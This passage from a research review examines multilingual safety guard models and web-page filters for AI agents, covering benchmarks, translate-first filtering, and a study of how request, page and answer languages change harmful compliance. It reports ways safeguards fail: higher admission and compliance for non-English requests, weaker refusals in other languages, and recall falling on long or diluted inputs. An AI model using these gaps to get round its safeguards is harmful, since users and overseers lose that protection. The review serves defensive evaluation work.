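On seven English benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9, with a miss rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. PolyGuard averaged 87.0 and Qwen3Guard (8B) 86.2. The 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard reached 92.1 and missed 7.7%. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model's false positive rate as 4.7% in the results and 3.5% in the abstract, so it is unclear whether that model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one. The paper also claims the best scores among open guards on multilingual benchmarks.

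These figures suggest that a guard can learn 46 languages and stay strong in English, provided the developer controls the mix of training data. In an earlier build, translated harmless prompts made up about two thirds of the data, so the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. The developers then capped how much data each language could contribute and protected the English records from cuts.

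The method is weakest where good translation is scarce. HaloGuard's developers used a second language model to check that each harmful prompt was still harmful after translation. In a pilot with one African language, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that had passed other accuracy checks, including a manual review. The developers then switched it off for three African languages. This was sensible given those results, but the remaining automatic filters check for refusals and garbled repetition, so they would miss a fluent translation that had changed the meaning.

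### Transfer from a few languages to many

Translating a whole safety dataset into every language is expensive, and for some languages nobody can do it well. Cross-lingual transfer is an alternative. If a guard represents related languages in similar ways, training it in one should improve it in the others.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a classifier on this principle. They started from XLM-R, a model of about half a billion parameters that had already learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages and that turns a sentence into a vector. They translated the prompts of MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged the vectors for each language *l*:

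μ*ₗ* = (1/*Nₗ*) Σ *eᵢ*

Here *eᵢ* is the vector for one sentence and *Nₗ* is the number of sentences. The result is a single point per language. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorted the 100 points into eight clusters. The clusters mostly follow language families, regions and scripts, so that Hindi, Tamil and Nepali share one and Swahili and Somali another. (Bansal and Mishra write that they settled on eight because it gave "maximal inertia", which cannot be quite right: inertia measures the spread within clusters and is highest when there is only one.)

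Bansal and Mishra picked one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all including English. They translated an English safety dataset of 30,000 examples into the other 12 and fine-tuned XLM-R to output "safe" or "unsafe". The resulting filter, CREST, had no safety training in the remaining 87 languages. They call the 13 high-resource, but the list includes Swahili, which Oppong and colleagues studied as a low-resource language. In at least one cluster, then, the transfer starts from a language with little data.

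CREST's main results cover its 13 training languages and 11 others that Bansal and Mishra count as low-resource. Over six test sets, the larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English. Its averages in the 11 new languages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, with a mean of 84.8. That mean is 1.5 points below English, a much smaller loss than those in UbuntuGuard. If the tests were sound, this would be strong evidence that multilingual filters can close the gap.

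Four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. Every flag is correct on such a set, which means that F1 depends on recall *r* alone:

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*), so *r* = F1 / (2 − F1)

Applying this to the four sets gives CREST an average recall of about 80% in English and 79% in the 11 new languages. The other two sets also contain harmless prompts, and there the average F1 falls from 81.7 in English to 77.5 in the new languages. The most likely explanation is that CREST flags more harmless prompts in the new languages, because its recall barely changes. This is an inference, not a measurement, since the two groups of test sets contain different prompts. HaloGuard's developers saw the same tendency, in a more extreme form, when they translated only harmful text.

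Even on the generous reading, CREST misses a fifth of harmful prompts in English. Most other guards do not support the 11 languages, and Bansal and Mishra did not test those guards there, so there are few results to compare with CREST's. In five European languages that several guards support, CREST and the half-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored within about a point of each other.

Bansal and Mishra also tested how well training in one language transfers to others. A model trained only on Hindi averaged 85.6 across 15 languages of the Indian cluster, while one trained only on Sindhi, which has much less text, averaged 78.0. In Assamese, a model trained on that language scored 84.7 and the Hindi model 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than the Sindhi model (86.1 against 85.6). So for these two languages, collecting safety data in the language would have gained almost nothing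 over using Hindi data.

The clusters seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. In the Indian languages, a model trained on Hindi beat one trained on Chinese by 3.6 points, but in the East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model won by only 0.8 points. Training on both gave the best results in both groups. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from learning in more than one language and script, with some added benefit from training on a related language.

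All of these scores come from machine-translated prompts. GPT-4.1 translated the prompts into low-resource languages outside India, with instructions to leave technical terms in English where appropriate. English words in a Hausa or Georgian sentence could give the classifier an easy clue, although real technical pages in many languages contain them too. CREST did worse on text that had not been translated for the test. On a collection of culturally sensitive questions, all labelled harmful, the larger model scored 56.8, which by the same formula is a recall of about 40%, while the smaller model's recall was about 53%. Bansal and Mishra see this weakness as a sign of what machine-translated data leaves out.

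### Judging against a written policy

PolyGuard, HaloGuard and CREST use a fixed definition of harm learned in training. A *policy-conditioned* guard, like some of those in UbuntuGuard, can also apply a written rule. A developer can change what counts as hazardous by editing that rule, and can write it in the language of the text being checked.

*BabelSafe* tests this in 13 language settings: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, two kinds of French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. GPT-5 extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, each in its original language. Language models then wrote requests and replies that follow or break the rules directly in that language, so no item is a translation. Five models, including GPT-5, labelled the items, and the team kept only those on which at least four agreed. The test set has about 20,000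 items.

BabelGuard, the guard model trained on this material, comes in two sizes. The version with 1.5 billion parameters only answers "safe" or "unsafe". The version with 7 billion takes a set of rules and a text, and returns a verdict, the rule that the text breaks and a short reason in English. The team gave the relevant rule to this version and to gpt-oss-safeguard. The other guards relied on their built-in definitions of harm. Each cell below gives recall and then the false positive rate:

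| Guard model | Simple requests | Harder requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| BabelGuard (1.5B) | 83% / 13% | 57% / 5% | 21% / 0% |
| BabelGuard (7B) | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |

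The larger BabelGuard shows almost no language gap. Across the 13 settings, its F1 ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 on simple requests (0.96 in English), from 0.88 to 0.93 on harder requests (0.92 in English) and from 0.62 to 0.68 on replies (0.66 in English). Several languages score higher than English on simple requests and on replies, but only Portuguese does on harder requests. This is probably the best evidence that a guard can perform equally well in English and other languages when its training covers them all. But every language tested has a great deal of text on the web, so these results cannot show that the same would be true of Somali or Lao.

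The comparison with other guards is harder to interpret. Many of the rules concern duties such as labelling AI-generated content or keeping a human in charge of a system. There is no reason to expect Qwen3Guard to classify a breach of such a rule as unsafe, so its 4% recall on harder requests is weak evidence of how well it reads Turkish. On six older multilingual test sets with more conventional definitions of harm, Qwen3Guard (8B) averaged an F1 of 0.69, PolyGuard 0.77 and the larger BabelGuard 0.82. BabelGuard's training data also included samples from two other projects whose tests are among those six. Without those samples, it averaged 0.79, still slightly ahead of PolyGuard.

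BabelGuard's training set also uses the same rules and templates as the BabelSafe test. To test the model on unfamiliar rules, the team held back a tenth of the rules during the first stage of training. On items about those rules, BabelGuard's recall was 65% for simple requests, 56% for harder ones and 27% for replies when it wasn't shown the rule. Showing it the rule raised these figures to 77%, 72% and 42%, and lowered the false positive rates. A written policy therefore helps a guard with harms it has not seen, which would suit a filter whose developer keeps finding new kinds of hazardous page. On unfamiliar rules, however, BabelGuard does no better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which had no BabelSafe training, does on the full test. Much of BabelGuard's lead in the table therefore comes from training on the test's rules and templates.

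BabelGuard is faster than gpt-oss-safeguard, taking about 1.5 seconds per item on one graphics processor compared with 13. If an agent fetched 20 pages for one question and gpt-oss-safeguard checked them one after another, the agent would wait over four minutes. Qwen3Guard (8B) took a third of a second per item, and the small BabelGuard took about a twentieth of a second.

Replies are the closest thing in BabelSafe to a web page, because they supply information rather than request it. The two strongest guards in the table, the larger BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, have their lowest recall on replies and each miss at least half of the harmful ones. BabelGuard's BabelSafe training data included no replies. The test replies are also deliberately borderline, and individual human readers agreed with the official label only 73% of the time. A page with explicit technical instructions should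 be easier to judge, but a guard trained mostly on requests may have learned to detect the wrong features.

A local-language policy probably matters less for hazardous pages than for the rules in BabelSafe. Advertising law differs between Brazil and Japan, but detail that would help someone do serious harm is much the same everywhere. The developer could keep one policy in English, which the UbuntuGuard results suggest is the safer choice for most guards in African languages.

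### Translating the page first

*Translate-first filtering* machine-translates each page into English and classifies the translation with an English guard. Nobody has to collect safety data in other languages, and every improvement to the English guard helps in all of them. According to Bansal and Mishra, existing guards often work this way.

Its recall depends on two things. Let *s* be the share of hazardous pages whose translation still contains the hazardous detail in recognisable form, and let *r*ₑ be the English classifier's recall on such translations. If the classifier passes all the others, recall for the whole system is

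*r* = *s* × *r*ₑ

Translating a page into English before classifying it catches more hazardous pages than a native-language classifier with recall *r*ₙ whenever *s* is greater than *r*ₙ / *r*ₑ, where *s* is the share of hazardous pages whose content survives translation and *r*ₑ is the English classifier's recall on those pages. If *r*ₑ is 0.95 and the native classifier's recall is 0.70, translation has to preserve the content of about 74% of hazardous pages to match it. If the native classifier's recall is 0.90, that threshold rises to about 95%. Translating first is therefore most attractive in languages that native classifiers handle badly, but translators tend to handle those languages badly too.

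A hazardous page only helps the user if the agent can understand it, and a model that understands a page can usually translate it. If the developer uses the agent's own model as the translator, in a separate context whose output goes only to the filter, the pages it garbles will mostly be ones the agent could not have used anyway. With comprehension of 0.90 and an English recall of 0.95, about 4.5% of hazardous pages would both pass the filter and be usable, compared with 27% for a native filter with recall of 0.70. This estimate is idealised because it assumes that translation succeeds on exactly the pages the agent understands. This approach also requires running a large model over every page, which gives up the main advantage of a small filter.

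CREST's tests contain something close to a direct comparison. IndicSafe is a set of prompts from South Asia with labels that reflect local norms, and Bansal and Mishra tested guards on both the Indian-language prompts and English versions of them:

| Guard model | Indian-language prompts (F1) | English versions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST, larger | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WalledGuard (0.5B, English only) | Not tested | 88.1 |
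| PolyGuard (7B) | Not tested | 91.4 |

The same classifier gains about three F1 points from reading English. An English-only guard of CREST's size gains six points over the larger CREST reading the originals, and PolyGuard gains nearly ten. On this evidence, a developer who can get good translations should use them. But the English versions may be cleaner than what a machine would produce from a messy web page, in which case the advantage in practice will be smaller. The prompts are also short, and F1 does not separate misses from false alarms.

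HaloGuard's developers translated from English into other languages, but the problems they recorded show how errors would also reach a classifier that relies on translation into English. The most awkward problem is that a safety-trained model may refuse to translate harmful text. Refusals and similar losses typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in low-resource ones. In one case the translator refused in Swahili, a detector that looked for English phrases missed the refusal, and it went into the training data as a harmless example. A translate-first filter that missed a refusal in the same way would classify it as safe, because the refusal itself is harmless text, and let the original page through.

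When a model refuses to translate a page, a developer could treat the refusal as a reason to block the page. HaloGuard's pipeline detects refusals in any language by comparing each output with 16 standard refusal phrases, using vectors that represent meaning. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for similarity and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so the two are easy to separate. This rule would block some harmless pages, since models also refuse to translate text that merely looks dangerous.

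Translators can also soften a text without refusing. HaloGuard's checker looks for translations that make a specific request vague, hedge its purpose or reduce it to a summary. A softened page would be especially hard to catch because it reads well and stays on topic but lacks the details that made the original hazardous. The filter would then pass the page, and the agent would read the original.

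Translation may omit some of the text. In one low-resource language, over a quarter of one provider's output consisted of repeated words. Partly to stop such repetition, HaloGuard's developers limited each translation to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That was ample for prompts, whose longest translation had 553 tokens, but it would cut off most of a long article. A filter that classifies translated pages needs some way to detect missing text.

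Technical vocabulary poses a different difficulty, because whether a page is hazardous can depend on a few substance names, quantities and conditions. A translator that gets one of these wrong may still score highly for quality if the rest of the page is fine. The ratings of 81 out of 100 in *PolyGuard* are averages over ordinary safety examples and do not measure how often specialist terms are translated correctly. It is unclear how much these errors would weaken a filter. A classifier may recognise the topic from the surrounding text even if the key term is wrong, and terms that stay in English or in international notation need no translation.

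A system could run both kinds of filter and block a page if either one flags it. This would catch pages that only one filter detects, but it would also add together most of their false alarms.

### Languages covered and languages tested

A guard's list of supported languages is weak evidence of how well it works in each. PolyGuard and BabelGuard were tested in all their listed languages, but those number only 17 and 13. CREST's list has 100 languages, while its main results cover 24, with a few more pooled together in other benchmarks. For the remaining languages, its performance is predicted from their position in a cluster. That prediction is reasonable, and the Assamese and Sindhi results support it, but it is not a measured miss rate.

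Guards also vary in how well they work in languages they weren't trained on. PolyGuard held its score in UbuntuGuard's African languages, none of which it was trained on. But in SEA-SafeguardBench, the smallest PolyGuard lost far more performance outside English than CREST, a guard of the same size, did in CREST's own tests. Some of that difference may come from the guards, but the metrics differ, and people had checked the Southeast Asian text in SEA-SafeguardBench.

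Evidence on commercial services is mixed as well. In the PolyGuard comparison, OpenAI's moderation service lost between 6 and 36 points outside English, and Google's lost between 2 and 9. Google's smaller losses show that a deployed classifier can come fairly close to its English performance in other languages, though its English performance was sometimes modest. Both services detect abusive or unsafe text in general, and a company may well use different classifiers around its own browsing agents. The services may also have changed since 2025.

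For low-resource languages, evidence is scarcest on false positives, where a weak filter would do its most visible damage. A developer who finds that a guard misses hazardous pages in some language can lower the threshold or add harmful examples. But without enough natural, harmless text in that language, the developer cannot tell whether the guard recognises hazards or merely flags pages because of their language. Ordinary web pages could easily supply much of that text, since they need no translation and nearly all of them are harmless.

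## The case that a page's language matters less than the request's and the answer's

A third view is that a page's language matters less than the languages of the request and the answer, because those mostly determine what an agent does with the page. If so, a hazardous Swahili page that gets past the filter is no more dangerous than an English one that does.

Nearly all the evidence comes from an October 2026 study in which Nawal and colleagues changed the languages of the request, the page and the answer one at a time. They used 296 harmful requests from a benchmark they had built for an earlier study. Each request is paired with a real English web page that directly helps with it. The user's message gives the page's address and asks for an answer based on the page. The model decides whether to call a fetching tool. If it does, it receives a stored copy of the page and writes its answer.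 Because the user supplies the address, a difference between languages cannot come from a search engine returning different pages.

The ten models form three groups: four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, two open-weight models of 27 and 31 billion, and four closed-weight models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4). None is among the strongest models today. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and the pages and answers were in the first five of these.

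### Two rates and two differences

The *admission rate* is the share of requests for which the model fetches the page. The *post-admission harm rate* is the share of scored answers judged harmful among those requests. In symbols:

AR(θ) = P(*c* = 1 | θ)

HR(θ) = P(*h* = 1 | *c* = 1, *s* = 1, θ)

θ is a combination of request, page and answer languages. The variable *c* is 1 if the model calls the tool, *s* is 1 if the answer has a usable score, and *h* is 1 if that score counts as harmful. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. An answer can score 3 just by engaging with the request and offering related content without precautions, so the harmful category includes much more than working instructions.

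Nawal and colleagues call the loss of safety between languages *SLIP*, for Safety Loss through Interlingual Processing. They define one difference for each rate:

Admission-side SLIP(*L*) = AR(request in *L*) − AR(request in English)

Response-side SLIP(*L*) = HR(answer in *L*) − HR(answer in English)

A positive value means the model is less safe in language *L*. For admission-side SLIP, the page stays in English. For response-side SLIP, the request stays in English and the page stays in *L*, and only the instruction about the answer's language changes.

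### The language of the request

Mean admission was 46.9% for English requests and 67.4% for requests in the other six languages, and each of the ten models fetched more pages on average when the request was not in English. The table gives each group's averages in English and across the other six languages. The last column excludes fetches that produced no scored answer.

| Models | Admission rate | Post-admission harm rate | Requests that led to a fetch and a harmful answer |
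|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | 61.7% → 86.6% | 64.3% → 54.6% | 32.3% → 43.5% |
| Open, 27–31B | 33.1% → 40.3% | 56.0% → 63.3% | 18.8% → 25.2% |
| Closed | 39.1% → 61.8% | 46.5% → 62.9% | 17.7% → 38.2% |

The closed models fetched more often and then helped more often. The small open models also fetched more often but then helped less often, and the rise in fetching was large enough that more requests still ended in a harmful answer.

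On requests that the closed models admitted and answered in both English and another language, harm was 19 to 39 points higher outside English, depending on the language. The models admitted more requests outside English, and the resulting change in the mix of requests could raise the harm rate, but it does not explain the closed models' results.

Poor translation could also raise admission by hiding what the user wants, so the team repeated the comparison using only translations that three judge models accepted as faithful. In the language with the weakest translations, the rise in admission shrank from 27.5 points to 23.3. The smaller effects were less stable. With a different translator, the closed models' rise for Hindi requests fell from 4.3 points to 1.0. Of the 296 requests, 80 were for copyrighted text, which the models fetched readily in every language. Without those requests, the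 closed models' admission rate rose mostly in the four lower-resource languages, where it was 60.2%, compared with 24.9% in English and 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi.

Perhaps the models just call tools more readily when a request is not in English. To test this, Nawal and colleagues kept the same pages and replaced each harmful request with a harmless request for a summary. They measured how well a model tells the two apart with the difference

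*S*(*L*) = P(*c* = 1 | harmless, *L*) − P(*c* = 1 | harmful, *L*)

The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in every language. Their *S* fell from 56.5 points in English to an average of 41.6 across Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. In the 3–14B models, it fell from 35.5 to about 12. The harmless requests are a weaker control than they appear, because the models already fetched nearly every harmless page in English, so a greater general tendency to call tools in other languages could have raised the rate only slightly. But in the 3–14B models, harmless fetching fell slightly outside English, from 97.2% to 94.9%, and a greater tendency to call tools would not cause that drop.

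In another test, the team told the closed models to consult the web but gave them no address, so the models had to supply one themselves. Admission was 14.9% in English and between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages. Most of the English calls concerned copyright, and without those requests the English rate was 1.6%. When only calls that pursued the harmful task were counted, admission was still higher outside English in 23 of 24 comparisons, with one tie. The test stopped at the tool call, so it measures the models' willingness to look for pages but not what they would have found.

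If the request's language causes the rise, translating the request into English before the model sees it should reduce it, and it did. In the closed models, average admission over the same four languages fell from 53.9% to 45.1%, compared with 39.1% for the original English requests. That removes about 60% of the rise. The rest might come from wording that changed during the two translations.

Some independent evidence supports an effect of request language. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models without any web pages. They gave the models 21 ordinary office tools and 108 harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants by sex, each written in five languages. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the models to refuse unethical requests, they carried out the harmful action more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in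 English. Without that instruction, they did so more often in Hindi and Spanish than in English, though the Hindi result weakened when the team used only scenarios with complete data. Chinese showed no reliable difference from English under either prompt.

The system prompt mattered more than the language in that experiment, since dropping its ethical instructions raised the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. The requests were also written in Portuguese and machine-translated without a systematic human check, so some of the gap between Portuguese and English could come from English versions that read differently from the originals.

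### The language of the page

Translating the page alone did much less. The request stayed in English, and the models had no instruction about the answer's language. The harm rate went from 64.3% to 63.4% in the 3–14B models and from 46.5% to 43.4% in the closed models, which are changes of −0.9 and −3.1 points. For single languages, the group averages moved by anything from −6.8 to +4.8 points. (The 27–31B models read the English and the translated pages under different length limits, so their results do not isolate the effect of language.)

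A likely reason is that the models usually kept answering in English when only the page was in another language. They did so in 83% to 98% of answers, depending on the group of models and the languages. When the request was in another language, the two larger groups gave only 6% to 24% of their answers in English.

The flat average includes two offsetting changes in the closed models. They refused on safety grounds in 49.1% of their answers with English pages and 43.2% with translated pages, but with translated pages they also declined in another 9.0% because of difficulties with the page's language. A model that read these languages better would have less reason to decline, so the flat result may not last as models improve.

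In the 3–14B models, harm rose from 68.9% to 74.0% when the page was translated if every answer counts equally, but fell by the 0.9 points above if every model does. Comparing the same model on the same request with both versions of the page showed no significant change in any of the four languages, so the rise in the pooled figure probably reflects which models supplied the scored answers. The results are also noisy. One small model's harm rate ranged from 22% to 52% between page languages, compared with 40% in English. "No consistent increase" is a fair description, but the data could not rule out a modest one.

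### The language of the answer

Nawal and colleagues then paired a request in English with a page in one of the four other languages. They used the system prompt to set the language of the answer, which was either English or the page's language.

In the closed models, harm rose from 50.3% when they answered in English to 57.4% when they answered in the page's language. Both figures come from 1,448 matched pairs, in which the same model fetched the same page for the same request under both language instructions. Most of the rise came from Chinese and Hindi, where it was 12.3 points (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5). In Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, which could be chance. A large fall in harm in one model's Swahili answers offset rises in the other three models.

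In the two 27–31B models, harm rose by a similar amount in Chinese and Hindi (12.5 points), but about 70% of the rise came from one model in one language. In the 3–14B models, harm did not change significantly in Chinese and Hindi, and it fell by 13.3 points in Igbo and Swahili, again mainly because of one model.

Among the closed models' pairs, 183 changed from non-harmful to harmful when the model had to answer in the page's language. In 95 of those, the model had refused under the English instruction. This is a fairly clear case of mismatched generalization, because the model received the same English request both times and could interpret it, but refused less reliably when it had to write in another language.

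The result does not seem to come from the judge scoring non-English text more harshly. When the team translated the answers into English and had GPT-4o score them again, the harm rate was 56.3%, nearly the same as before. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the harm rate rose from 48.7% to 54.1%. A harder problem is that the models saw the language instruction before deciding whether to fetch a page. The matched pairs include only requests for which a model fetched a page under both instructions, and these requests may not be typical.

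In the same four languages, translating the request raised the closed models' harm rate by about 23 points, requiring an answer in the page's language raised it by 7, and translating the page lowered it by 3. These effects overlap because a translated request usually gets an answer in the same language, but their ranking matches what the third view predicts.

### When a low harm rate is not a refusal

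The 3–14B models have a lower post-admission harm rate outside English, but this may only be because they cannot do the task. The judge labels confused answers non-harmful, as it does refusals.

To test how well the models understood the requests, the team gave each model only the request, without a tool or page. The model had to summarise the request in one English sentence and say whether it was harmful. GPT-4o then judged whether the summary captured what the user wanted. The 3–14B models succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages. In those four languages, the 27–31B models succeeded for 60.1% to 92.9% of requests, and the closed models for 73.5% to 94.7%.

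When a small model fetches a page for a request it cannot read, the fetch does not show a willingness to help with anything harmful. The closed models mostly understood the requests and still fetched more pages, so lack of comprehension can explain at most part of their rise in admission.

The team also had GPT-5.4-mini sort the non-harmful answers into four categories:

- *genuine refusal*, where the model rejects the task or offers a safe alternative
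- *language deflection*, where it declines because of the language of the page or answer
- *realization failure*, where it misunderstands the task, writes incoherently or stays too general to be of use
- *harm-like* answers, which GPT-5.4-mini considered at least partly harmful although GPT-4o had not

When the 3–14B models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of their non-harmful answers were genuine refusals and 51.5% were deflections or failures. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% were deflections or failures. Vague answers may sometimes be a deliberate way of withholding help. Excluding them, deflections and failures come to 34.5% in Chinese and Hindi and 62.5% in Igbo and Swahili. In the larger open models and the closed models, genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% of non-harmful answers in every language.

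For English requests, 64.3% of the 3–14B models' answers were harmful and about 8.2% were failures (unusable answers). For requests in the four lower-resource languages, 52.7% were harmful and 22.0% were failures. Excluding failures, the harmful share is 70% in English and 68% in the other languages. Almost all of the apparent gain in safety comes from the failures, and the share of refusals barely changed (25.7% in English and 24.1% in the other languages).

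The team's comparison of individual requests supports the same conclusion. Excluding copyright, harm was about the same in the lower-resource languages as in English (71.0% versus 67.9%) on requests that a small model had understood. On requests it had not understood, harm fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7%. A developer who measured only harm could conclude that a model was safe in Lao, then find that a better model with the same safety training was unsafe in that language.

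These categories come from an automated judge, and no human checked them. The harm scores are better supported in some languages than in others. Native speakers of English, Chinese and Hindi agreed with GPT-4o on 85%, 81% and 78% of a sample of answers. No native speaker checked the scores in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, and a Gemini judge called fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four. Measuring admission rates requires no judge, because the tool calls are in the record.

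### What an output check could add

If a page's language has little effect on the answer, other safeguards can still work when a page filter is weak in that language. Suppose a filter misses a hazardous page in Igbo, but the user wrote in English and will get an answer in English. The model can still refuse, and its refusal training is mostly in English. A guard model can then check the finished answer, and it too handles English best.

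This is an inference from the page result. Nawal and colleagues did not measure an output check in their language study, and the two safeguards they tried act earlier. One added warnings to the system prompt and the tool description, which together cut admission of harmful requests from 67.7% to 55.8% in the 3–14B models. The other translated requests into English, as described above.

In an earlier, English-only study, Nawal and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 (8B) check each answer together with the request. This output check cut harmful answers from 46.4% to 5.1%, with a false positive rate of 21% to 25%. But the guard was given openly harmful requests. An output check may do much worse when an innocent question turns up a hazardous page, as the same guard's results on harmless prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench suggest.

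The argument can be put as a product. Let *r* be the page filter's recall, *h* the share of missed hazardous pages that lead to a harmful answer, and *o* the output check's recall. The share of hazardous pages that end in a harmful answer reaching the user is then

(1 − *r*) × *h* × (1 − *o*)

The page result says that *h* hardly depends on the page's language. With an English answer, *o* should not depend on it much either. The table uses invented recall figures and sets *h* at 0.45 throughout, which is close to the closed models' rate for English requests:

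| Page | Answer | *r* | *o* | Harmful answers that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.2% |
| Low-resource language | English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.4% |
| Low-resource language | Same language | 0.70 | 0.70 | 4.1% |

The risk is about three times lower when the answer is in English than when it is in the page's language. But the page's language still multiplies the risk by six, because the filter misses six times as many pages and the output check lowers the risk across languages without closing that gap. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates also assumes that their errors are independent, which understates the risk if both have trouble with the same topics.

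Answers are more practical to check than pages because an agent may fetch 20 pages for one answer. A developer can therefore use a larger guard for the answer, or translate it first. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on the original and the English translation for 95.3% of the closed models' answers. This suggests that translating answers before checking them could work, although GPT-4o is far larger than most guards and was also given the harmful request.

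This argument depends on the answer being in English, which it won't be for many users. Someone who writes in Swahili will usually get a reply in Swahili, so the output check has to work in a language that guards may handle badly, and in which the model's own refusals are also less reliable. Developers also can't always predict the answer's language from the instructions. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varies the languages of the instruction, the content and the response separately, and reports that some models gave the right answer in the wrong language. An output check therefore needs to identify the language of each answer.

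A check on the answer's text also misses the agent's tool calls. Bonás and colleagues found that in 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the call was harmful even though the model's text contained a refusal or an ethical objection. This matters little for an agent that only reports what it has read, because the harm is in the text. An agent that can also send messages or change files needs a check on its tool calls.

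### How far the page result carries

The study had no external page filter, so every page that a model fetched went straight into its context. It therefore measured what happens after a page gets through, but not how many pages a filter would let through. In the product above, the study measured *h*, but language may matter most through *r*.

GPT-5.4 translated the pages from English, and two judge models rated 97% to 99.7% of the translations in each language as keeping the harmful subject and the technical detail. Translation is the right way to isolate the effect of language because it keeps the content the same. But it also means that every page covered a subject that was probably in the models' training data in English. A page by a native writer might use local names and abbreviations that the model was not trained on, or might contain something that no English page does. It is hard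 to say whether such pages would lead to more or less harm.

The page results are also limited because they average over 296 requests on different topics. Only 42 of the requests concern chemical or biological harm, and 50 concern computer intrusion. The largest group is the 80 copyright requests, for which a harmful answer is one that reproduces protected text.

The most serious objection is that none of the ten models had undergone knowledge removal, so a model could often have drawn on what it already knew. A page in Hindi might then only set the topic, and the model could write the harmful details from memory. If most harmful answers arise this way, it is not surprising that the page's language makes little difference.

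Nawal and colleagues found that pages arguing against a harmful act merely trigger what the model already knows. They based this partly on tracing the answers of two Qwen models. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not occur on the page, and most answers resembled what the model wrote with its refusals disabled and no page. But pages that argue against an act offer little to copy. The language study used pages that directly help with the act, and nobody has traced the sources of the answers models gave after reading them.

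One result in the language study suggests that such pages do supply content. Even with copyright requests excluded, 53.7% of the lower-resource-language requests that the 3–14B models had failed to understand in testing still led to harmful answers. In those cases the models were presumably passing on content from the page, which was in English in that test. The evidence is indirect, because comprehension was tested in a separate run and the page's address may have revealed the topic.

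A model without the knowledge would have only the page to draw on, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when they were given the passage along with the questions. The page's language could then matter a great deal, in either direction. Harm would fall by much more than the 3 points seen in the closed models if the model could not read the language, but if it read the language well, the outcome would depend heavily on the page filter. An experiment could test this by comparing the answers of a model with filtered training data and ordinary assistant training when it is given no page, an English page and a translated page.

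The objection does less to weaken the case for output checks. If a model reads something hazardous on an Igbo page and repeats it in English, an English guard has a chance to find it in the answer.

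## Whether filters tested on short prompts work on retrieved pages

Nearly all the recall figures so far come from short texts. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, drew on 17 safety benchmarks in which the average prompt has between 8 and 182 words and the average reply between 60 and 272. A web page can have several thousand words, and it differs from a prompt in other ways that could change a filter's recall:

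| How a page differs from a benchmark prompt | Likely effect on recall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is longer | Lower | Direct tests, mostly in English |
| Harmless text surrounds the hazardous part | Lower | Direct tests, mostly in English |
| It explains instead of asking | Lower, at least for guards trained on requests | A comparison of requests with English pages |
| It states no intent | Lower | The same comparison |
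| It uses technical terms | Could go either way | Very little |
| It mixes languages | Could go either way | One test with Chinese text, and research on toxic language |

### Length and dilution

Chen and colleagues placed short harmful prompts and replies inside harmless text from English Wikipedia, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They ran 13 guard models on these, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. On average, the guards caught 73% of the harmful items in 256-word inputs, 61% at about 1,000 words, 44% at about 4,000 and 23% at about 32,000. Their accuracy on harmless items fell by only about a percentage point, so the main effect of longer inputs was that the guards answered "safe" more often.

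Guards vary widely in how well they handle long inputs. The table shows recall for five guards, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. The last column gives the false positive rate on the shortest inputs.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words | False positives, 256 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 15% |
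| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 4% |

Three of the five filters lose little performance at 4,000 words, already the length of a long article. They also flag more harmless items than the other two, although many of the harmless items are designed to resemble harmful ones.

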